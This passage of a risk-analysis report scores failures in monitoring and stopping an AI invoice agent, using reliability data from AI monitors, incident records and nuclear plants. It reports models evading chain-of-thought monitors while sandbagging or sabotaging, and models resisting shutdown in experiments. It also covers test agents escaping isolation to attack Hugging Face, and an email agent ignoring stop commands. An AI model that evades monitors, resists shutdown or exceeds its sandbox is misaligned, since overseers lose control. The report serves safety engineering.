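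A less sensitive monitor could therefore stop more fraud. At present, the monitor misses one forgery in 30 and the clerk approves a third of those it holds, so the company pays about 36 per cent of forgeries. If a new monitor missed one in ten, but the shorter queue helped the clerk reject nine in ten of the forgeries held, the company would pay 19 per cent. The clerk's improvement is an assumption, but there is some evidence that people check less carefully as requests pile up.

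In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made automatic review the default for many users of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. According to Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

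Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers' task differed from that of the clerk, who sees only payments that a monitor has flagged. But 1,053 commands are much better evidence than the 11 programming tasks behind the highest earlier estimate for unread approvals. The clerk's company should probably raise the top of its occurrence range for mode 3 from 9 to 10, which brings the highest RPN to 420.

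Hyrax also reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. People may check better when they face fewer, larger decisions, but plans may also contain more to object to.

### Different tests give different miss rates

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, and the second rechecks what the first flags. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises the results for March 2026. On 10,000 real actions, the false alarm rate was 8.5 per cent after the first stage and 0.4 per cent after both. On 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

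Among the million actions, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage means missing ten more harmful actions but avoiding about 81,000 false alarms, which seems worthwhile if people have to read the alarms.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that found a much higher miss rate. The test's 128 scenarios covered four routine jobs, such as restarting a service, and deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. A language model labelled the agent's 253 actions, and humans verified the labels. The classifier missed 81 per cent of the harmful actions and flagged 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

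Part of the problem was that only 160 actions reached the third tier of checks, where the miss rate was 70.3 per cent. The rates BestHub reports are exactly consistent with every block happening at that tier. If that is what happened, 51 of the 142 harmful actions never reached it, and a better classifier there would not have caught them.

The table uses mode 4's severity and detection scores of 8 to show how much the choice of test could affect the score for missed forgeries.

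| Test of the classifier | Miss rate | Occurrence | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 4 | 256 |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to people | 11% | 5 | 320 |
| 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% | 6 | 384 |
| 142 harmful actions in the outside test | 81% | 9 | 576 |

These results can all be correct, because each applies to a different mix of actions. The classifier may also have changed between tests. The 52 real cases are probably closest to ordinary use, but with so few, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. A real case can also enter a test only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's log of such incidents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, but the log probably lacks the incidents that were hardest to notice.

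### An alarm can come after the harm

OpenAI monitors customers' agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the agent's written reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end a conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor's result, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For the invoice company, a delay of several minutes would rarely matter for a payment queued until four o'clock, but the monitor would be too late to stop an email.

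The monitor's coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply it to requests made through one interface. Through another, some requests carry nothing that links them to each other, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't follow the whole task or pause it automatically. The invoice team should therefore list "our connection limits the supplier's monitoring" as a possible cause of mode 4.

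OpenAI also used its monitor to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 simulated programming tasks based on its own staff's work. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. It flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which only false alarms and synthetic tests have ever triggered.

Astra may get fewer flags than Sol because it behaves better or because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. For misses to explain the whole difference, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved overall. Misses could still explain some of the difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

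### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may be able to tell whether an agent did something wrong on purpose or by mistake. If the invoice agent passes a forged invoice, the payment looks the same in either case.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assessed whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. These models weren't trying to hide anything, and the researchers say developers also need tests with deliberately evasive models.

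OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra. In the first kind, Astra did a task and a monitor, usually GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it identifies. The monitor in the million-action example would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, even though more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. A high score is therefore a poor guide to the clerk's workload.

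Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor was given only the reasoning, and generally also when it was given everything. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. When the monitor was given only the actions, Astra scored higher than Sol on monitorability, but in one test this was because it hid leaked figures less well.

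In the second kind of test, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and varied what the instructions said about the monitor.

| What Astra did | Instructions about the monitor | What the monitor saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy system | None | Reasoning | 100% |
| Attacked a decoy system | Mentioned the monitor | Reasoning | Substantially less |
| Attacked a decoy system | Any of those tested | Everything | 100% |
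| Failed test questions on purpose | Told Astra to evade it | Reasoning | Under 11% |
| Did programming work badly on purpose | Told Astra to evade it | Reasoning | 0% |
| Did programming work badly on purpose | Told Astra to evade it | Everything | 2% |

On the test questions, the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures. The 2 per cent figure comes from the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, and the other results come from monitors built for the tests.

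The invoice team should give different kinds of agent misconduct separate detection scores. A monitor has a good chance of catching an attack if it can see the agent's actions. Deliberately careless invoice checking is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary error, so it might deserve a 9 or 10. These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, so the team can't use them to set an occurrence score for either.

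A monitor may also detect misbehaviour without promptly alerting anyone. In a test of software sabotage, a specialised monitor with full visibility caught nearly every case, but the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes assigned the sabotage too low a priority to trigger an immediate alert to the security team. On the invoice worksheet, this would be a late alert, not a miss.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra. The model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, it could solve maths problems rated at about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but the institute didn't test whether Astra does so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long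 reasoning should still leave evidence.

A customer may not see the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return the raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI provides only summaries. In the institute's tests, up to 80 per cent of Astra's summaries were missing on long tasks. An invoice company that runs its own monitor may therefore have little to check except the model's actions.

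How much a model's actions reveal also varies between models, so a company that changes its model needs to measure this again. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that process information through the same layers several times before producing each word. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, the actions-only score on a legal task fell from 93 to 32 per cent for the smaller model but rose from 96 to 99 per cent for the larger one.

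### When broken software hides the errors

The monitors in the trial by Boston and colleagues used records of how the early-stage agent had processed each set of documents. Some examined single runs, some compared runs, and one checked whether every expected document had passed through the system. They covered the quality of the results, whether the agent had followed the intended procedure, and how efficiently it worked.

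One monitor produced 10,057 of the 10,453 findings, or about 46 in every run. It compared the data the agent had extracted with the source documents, and the agent was reading every document as an invoice. The step meant to compare documents with one another also received nothing to compare, so it passed everything.

The triage rules left these repetitive findings to automatic tracking. Excluding the simulation's 220 spurious findings, people received only 23 of the 97 findings from monitors that compared runs.

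The planted errors covered five types and four levels of difficulty, and the researchers ran the same companies' documents with and without them. The errors made no difference to the findings, so the monitors' detection score for them would be 10. Boston and colleagues expect monitors to become useful for finding such errors once developers repair the underlying defects, but they haven't tested this.

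The monitors revealed serious defects, although the researchers already knew about them. The invoice team could copy the paired design by testing a genuine and a forged version of each invoice. If the monitor's output never changes, the team should look for a broken connection before adjusting the monitor's sensitivity.

The team should be more careful about copying the thresholds. Most of the statistical monitors flagged values more than two standard deviations from the average in the bad direction. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary values lie that far out in that direction. A monitor that checked one measure on each of the company's 400 daily payments would therefore raise about nine false alarms a day.

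### Why a second monitor may miss the same forgery

If two monitors each miss one forgery in 30 and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 900. Monitors built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure is likely to be worse. When both have the same miss rate m, the chance that both miss a forgery is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same forgeries.

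Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations between the errors of language models judging which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were correct about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

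With that correlation, the two invoice monitors would both miss about one forgery in 52. Adding the second monitor would reduce misses by a little over 40 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if they were independent. Shared faults limited the benefit of a second stop route in the same way.

More judges add less information than their number suggests. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

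n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made ten judges from five smaller models by giving each model two different prompts. The ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4. The researchers warn that the equivalent number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

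Buying the second monitor from another supplier may help less than expected. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 in this study, about the same as the 0.40 among three models from Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

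A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better addition. The errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07. If the company added a small model that missed 30 per cent of forgeries, with the same correlation, about one forgery in 63 would get past both monitors. That is slightly fewer than with a second leading model, but the small model might also raise many more false alarms.

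A different type of software isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised judging program, and the language models repeated nearly all of the program's confident errors. Giving the second monitor different information would probably help more. For example, an ordinary program could compare the bank account on each invoice with the supplier's record. A convincing forged letter wouldn't affect the result unless somebody had already used it to change the record.

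### New kinds of forgery

A test set can show how often a monitor catches the kinds of forgery in the set. It can also reveal a broken monitor and show whether an update has made the monitor worse at familiar cases. It can't show how many future forgeries will be of a kind that nobody thought to include.

Suppose that u is the share of next year's forgeries that are new in kind, and that the monitor misses all of them. The overall miss rate is then:

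(1 − u) × m + u

If m is one in 30 and u is 10 per cent, the overall miss rate is 13 per cent, and the occurrence score for mode 4 rises from 4 to 5. Planting ten times as many familiar forgeries would estimate m more precisely but give no information about u, which accounts for most of the misses.

Having someone outside the team invent forgeries would help, because that person may think of methods the team has overlooked. Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. The invoice company should also retest when criminals' methods change, which can happen even if its own system stays the same.

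Direct evidence about u comes from forgeries that the monitor missed but somebody found another way, for example when a supplier complained that its money hadn't arrived. For each one, the company should record how the forgery worked, whether the test set contained anything similar, and how long the forgery went undiscovered.

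## Records of deployed systems

Records of ordinary use might show how often criminals invent new forgeries and how people behave in a real emergency, which planted forgeries and rehearsed stops can't show. These records can support an occurrence score only if they include the times a safeguard worked as well as the times it failed.

### What stops harmful AI systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, to study how AI systems are stopped in practice. His copy, from May 2026, contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

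In 972 of these incidents (80 per cent), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as having stopped the system. The other 241 ended in various ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government or agency order | 58 | 24% |
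| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The stop command in the invoice worksheet belongs in the last row, which is the least common. A bank that blocks the agent's account would belong in the row above, so the worksheet should list the bank's power to do this separately.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents in which it was not stopped. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, because nobody had built the technical means or had the legal authority to require its use. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

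| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems with no autonomy | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The invoice agent is agentic and would cause economic harm, and the table's rows for those two categories suggest opposite conclusions about it. Perez reports that 24 of the 35 agentic cases involved physical harm, and that the technical means were missing in 22 of those. That leaves 11 agentic cases with other kinds of harm, and the technical means were missing in eight of them. These 11 cases are the closest matches to the invoice agent, but they are a very small sample.

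The legal gaps also matter less to a company that examines its own agent. Many of them involve systems that the operator could have switched off but that no outsider could force it to switch off. The invoice company would record the same event on its worksheet as a failure to decide.

### How far the two coders agreed

The models chose the same answer in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

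κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The three values were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For the question of what stopped the system, a kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement, because the answer was so often "nothing". The models' agreement was 17 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 37.

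These disagreements have a fairly small effect on the 80 per cent figure for incidents without a stop. Perez settled the remaining disputed cases against his own thesis, and settling them the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the figure was 82.6 per cent. Both models can still make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower.

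The finding that legal authority was usually missing is less robust. Perez's rules automatically classed harm from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Classing those 249 cases as technical instead, on the ground that no reliable filter for such content exists, would reduce the legal share from 80 to about 41 per cent.

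The rule has little effect on the agentic cases, but that result has its own weaknesses. The models classified how autonomous a system was less reliably than what stopped it, so Perez decided the disputed cases himself. He also chose to break the cases down by autonomy only after he saw the data.

Most of the disagreement was over whether a stop was unused or absent. The models split on 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez counted these as unused stops unless another rule applied. The true number of unused stops could therefore be well below 340.

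### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

The database collects things that went wrong, and Perez notes that a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to enter it. The absence of a stop in 80 per cent of recorded incidents therefore does not justify giving the shutdown function an occurrence score of 9.

Let f be the true share of demands on which the stop fails, and let k be how many times likelier a failure is to enter the database than a success. The ratio of failures to successes in the database is then:

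k × f / (1 − f)

Perez's ratio is about four to one. The true failure rate that would produce it depends on k.

| How much likelier a failure is to enter the database (k) | True failure rate | Occurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 80% | 9 |
| 10 times | 29% | 7 |
| 100 times | 3.8% | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 0.4% | 2 |

Nobody knows k, so the 1,213 incidents are compatible with almost any score. The database includes near harms, and a stop may have prevented some of them, but it doesn't label which ones, so they can't be used to estimate k.

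Engineers avoid this problem by recording exposure, which is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. Pan and colleagues show why exposure matters, using data from driverless cars tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report the number of miles driven and each disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles between disengagements |
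|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 12,000 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 8,300 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1,700 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 4,400 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Pony AI had the fewest, at nearly three times Waymo's rate.

Disengagements per mile can still mislead if the events are not independent. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but its disengagements varied more from month to month than they would have if each were independent. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. The invoice company could also mistake a cluster of related events for a trend, since one gang may send 30 forgeries in a week.

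The figures also leave out dangerous moments when nobody took over. They measure how often cars left autonomous mode, but an occurrence score for override should be based on the share of necessary takeovers that didn't happen.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring AI agents' exposure in hours of work or tool calls, and report that no public collection yet links agents' failures to such totals. The invoice company can make this link for its own agents because it already counts its payments. It also needs to record every stop command, including tests, and how long each copy took to halt.

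### A shutdown function with good records

Nuclear power stations have kept such records for decades. A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and inserts control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction if a reading passes its limit. Engineers call this a trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published studies of these systems for four reactor makers. Its *Reliability Study* reports on Westinghouse (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) and General Electric (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999) cover 1984 to 1995. Those on Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox (both Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2002) extend to 1998.

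| Reactor maker | Automatic trip fails about once in | Share of failure probability from common causes | Reduction if operators can also trip the reactor by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (analogue design) | 45,000 demands | 95% | 75% |
| General Electric | 170,000 | nearly 100% | 55% |
| Combustion Engineering (four designs) | 130,000 to 150,000 | 99% | 13 to 78% |
| Babcock & Wilcox (two designs) | 630,000 and 1.3 million | over 99% | 48% and 99% |

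All of these would score 1 for occurrence on the invoice company's scale, which stops at one failure in 1,000.

For Westinghouse reactors, the engineers reviewed about 15,000 event records and separated failures that could prevent a trip from those that could not, such as a breaker that opened when it shouldn't have. They counted an unplanned trip or routine test as a demand only if they could tell which components it exercised. A test also had to resemble a real trip closely enough.

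Even so, the record of whole systems is too short to establish such low probabilities. Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips in the period, and the protection system never failed completely. With no failures to count, Eide and colleagues used a standard statistical method that in effect assumes half a failure. It gives an estimate of about one failure in 3,700 demands, and including the monthly tests lowers this to about one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming one in 45,000 directly would take about 136,000 demands without a failure, or about 320 years at the rate of those 12 years.

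The lower estimate comes from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would disable the whole system. Components fail often enough for their failures to be counted. For example, one type of coil that opens the trip breakers failed eight times in about 13,000 demands. The invoice company could similarly count attempts and failures separately for delivering the stop command, cancelling the bank login and clearing the queue. Some of these steps happen far more often than a full stop, so their records would grow faster.

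A fault tree is accurate only if it correctly identifies which failures can happen together. Common-cause failures account for nearly all of the estimated risk in reactors, although they are a small part of all component failures. In the Westinghouse study, the probability of a common-cause failure was generally between 0.2 and 4 per cent of the probability that a single component would fail. Shared faults also made up most of the calculated probability of failure for the invoice company's two stop routes, and more frequent tests increase their share. If staff tested both routes monthly and only 4 per cent of faults disabled both, those faults would make up 89 per cent of the remaining probability of failure.

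The last column of the table shows how hard it is to build a separate route. The studies of General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors assume that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand 1 time in 100, so a manual trip that shares nothing with the automatic one should prevent 99 per cent of failures. Only one Babcock & Wilcox design achieves this. In General Electric reactors, both kinds of trip depend on the same valves. The invoice company should check whether its stop command and the switch at the bank share a login, network or member of staff before it claims that the switch makes the command 100 times more reliable.

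Reactor records also support frequent testing. Staff at Babcock & Wilcox plants found the component failures mainly through tests and routine inspections, and found none during a real trip. Eide and colleagues believe that testing a tenth of the control rods every four months in General Electric reactors helped expose slowly developing valve faults before they could disable the system.

The reactor numbers don't transfer to AI. Across all makers, about 80 per cent of the common-cause events came from normal wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification. Software doesn't wear out, and an AI system may try to avoid a shutdown, which a relay can't do. Reactor makers also build the same system many times, so the Westinghouse study could combine 544 reactor-years of experience. The invoice company, with a test every month and a real stop every two years, has 12 or 13 demands a year.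 It would need about 240 years without a failure to justify an occurrence score of 1. A hundred companies with the same arrangement could together reach that total in under two and a half years if they reported every demand.

### What people do in the cockpit and at the keyboard

Aviation records show how often people decline to use an override. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots carry out the required go-around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. The failure rate is therefore about 97 per cent, which would score 10 for occurrence. It is a true rate because the total includes unstable approaches that ended in an uneventful landing.

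Pilots have far more training than the invoice clerk and far more to lose, so training and motivation alone are unlikely to solve the problem of unread approvals. An important difference is that a pilot who goes around has to abandon a plan he is already carrying out, while the clerk has to reject someone else's request. But experience rewards carrying on in both jobs, because most unstable approaches presumably end safely and nearly every payment the monitor holds is genuine. The pilots' figure is therefore a reason to keep the top of the range for unread approvals at 10, but it gives little indication of where in the range the clerk falls.

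Records from users of coding agents are closer to the clerk's work but harder to interpret. Hyrax reported a 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. This is not comparable to the pilots' 97 per cent, because every unstable approach requires a go-around, whereas most permission prompts are for harmless actions. Suppose that users see 1,000 prompts, of which ten are for harmful actions, and reject 30. Those 30 could include all ten harmful ones or none, so a 97 per cent approval rate is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 100 per cent.

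Interruptions have the same limitation. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble, or they may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the times users should have interrupted but didn't.

Checking a random sample of the clerk's decisions would not help much either. She approves roughly 10,000 held payments a year, and about four are forgeries, so a manager who rechecked 100 of them would have about a 1 in 25 chance of finding any. Planting test forgeries among the held payments is more practical when harmful cases are this rare.

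### What developers disclose

A company that can't collect enough records of its own might look to its supplier for them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, the kind on which a company might build an invoice agent. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including when it needs approval, how users can monitor it and whether it has an emergency stop.

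No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17 per cent). The share was much higher for safety, at 135 of 240 fields (56 per cent). Agent-specific safety evaluations had been published for only four of the 30 agents.

A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public material and did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The index is also about ten months old, and suppliers may have published more since. But a buyer can't base a score on a safeguard that nobody describes. The invoice company could make disclosure a condition of the contract and ask how many stop commands customers gave last year, how many failed and how long the rest took.

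Nearly all the agents in the index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This is a common-cause risk, since a fault in one model family could affect many products at once. It also means that one supplier may see thousands of stops a year across closely related systems, enough to calculate a failure rate that no single customer could calculate from its own records.

### Why resistance is rare in the records and common in tests

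Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as resistance to being stopped. In one, from 2022, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, from 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. In shutdown experiments, by contrast, three leading models resisted in about nine out of ten runs when the researchers gave no instruction to comply.

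Resistance may be rarer in deployment because the experiments create unusual conditions. Clear instructions reduced resistance sharply in the experiments, in some cases to zero, and companies may give their agents clearer instructions than the researchers did. Developers may also have trained the behaviour out of some products. If these are the main reasons for the low number of cases in the records, that number is reassuring.

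However, the records contain very few occasions on which an agent like those in the experiments could have resisted. A system can resist only if somebody tries to stop it, and nothing stopped the harm in 80 per cent of the incidents. When someone did intervene, they usually withdrew a product or obtained an order against a company, neither of which depends on the system's cooperation.

Perez counted 120 incidents with agentic systems, about 38 of which ended in a stop. Most of these systems were probably vehicles and robots. Only six of the 30 agentic cases in which the technical means to stop were missing involved software agents. If the same share applies to the 38 stops, about eight involved software agents. Neither of the two resistance cases involved a software agent, but eight stops without resistance are still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 31 per cent.

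The records may also describe some resistance as something else. The two coders worked from the database's summary and at most eight reports of each incident, and these reports rarely include an agent's logs. If an agent ignored a stop command, a journalist might reasonably write that the system had malfunctioned. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which counted every failed attempt to restore human control, whatever the cause, found 42 in 695 incidents, a far higher share than two in 1,213. The coders could also have identified resistance where there was none. The taxi may have been following its ordinary driving rules, and Grok's operators may have made a poor first correction.

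Half of the incidents in Perez's data date from 2024 or earlier, before the models in the shutdown experiments came out. His copy of the database also predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict much less than they appear to. The experiments measure how often particular models resist under particular conditions, and the incident records contain too few comparable stops to show whether deployed agents do the same. The invoice team can't use the two cases in 1,213 to lower its occurrence score for an agent that blocks the stop command. Its five scorers gave scores ranging from 2 to 8, and the records don't justify a narrower range.

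## Investigations of single failures

An investigation of one failure can show which step failed, what people knew at the time, and how one fault made another worse, but it can't establish a failure rate. The invoice team can also ask whether an FMEA would have listed the failure beforehand and what score the failure would have received.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

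The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the warnings began in May. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the last column lists the closest step and guide word in the invoice team's grid.

| Date | What happened | Step and guide word |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Reach someone able to act: absent |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Trigger: absent |
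| 5 July | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software store, which OpenAI then took offline | Trigger: late |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Stay stopped: not sustained |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these tests | Capture: absent |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Understand: absent |
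| 20 July | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents and blocked the test | Trigger: late |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the main model | Halt every copy: partial |

A grid of guide words would probably have included all of these rows. One entry in the invoice team's grid, "Manager allows a restart before anyone finds the fault", comes close to describing what happened on 7 July. Scoring the rows would have been harder. Teams usually score each failure as if everything else works, including the isolation around the test. If agents can't get out, letting a test continue after a warning seems to do little harm, so the team might have given it a severity of 3.

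OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, but the company reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

The test itself was a likely cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Giving agents an acceptable way to report an impossible task might have prevented much of the trouble.

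It is less clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and responded to the intrusion. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. The attack may therefore have ended partly by luck, which an FMEA team shouldn't count as a safeguard that worked.

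METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but it may have left out other errors. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asks about reports that somebody disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He writes that OpenAI has not confirmed or denied these reports in any document.

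### An instruction that the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, let an agent built on OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to ask before acting, but it started deleting messages. She wrote "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. It had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program by hand.

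Yue said the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small trial inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. In the grid, this is a confirmation step that was "not sustained".

The confirmation step and the stop message both depended on the agent reading text and acting on it, so anything that impaired its handling of instructions could defeat both. On a worksheet, they would still look like two safeguards. Ending the program worked because it didn't require the agent to follow an instruction.

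The trial inbox also shows how a test can pass without resembling a real demand. The invoice company should rehearse its stop at the end of the month, when four copies are running and the mailbox is full. The measured time should include the manager's walk to the right computer, because an agent that queues 400 payments in an eight-hour day can queue another ten during a 12-minute walk.

### Two breakers with the same fault

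On 25 February 1983, the automatic protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey signalled two breakers to open, and neither did. Opening either one would have dropped the control rods and stopped the nuclear reaction. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The manual command worked because it also operated a second release mechanism on each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigation found that the mechanism that failed on both breakers had been poorly maintained.

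The same failure had happened three days earlier. An operator had given the manual command at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the reactor shut down as expected. Staff discovered the earlier failure only when they reviewed the computer's record of events.

A successful override had hidden a failed shutdown. The invoice company could miss a fault in the same way. Suppose a supplier happens to phone the clerk, and the call leads her to reject a forged invoice. She has prevented the loss, but somebody still needs to check whether the monitor flagged the invoice.

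An FMEA would certainly have listed "breaker fails to open". But an analyst considering one failure at a time would have assumed that the other breaker worked, and so recorded the effect as a loss of backup, with a severity of perhaps 2. At Salem both breakers failed together twice in four days. If each had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would have failed together only once in a million.

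The regulator later required the automatic signal to operate the other release mechanism as well in all reactors of this type. The Westinghouse record of 1,845 trips without a complete failure does not include Salem's failures because it begins in 1984.

### Scores that assumed somebody would respond

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing considered in advance what would happen if the system did this without cause, and rated the result "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

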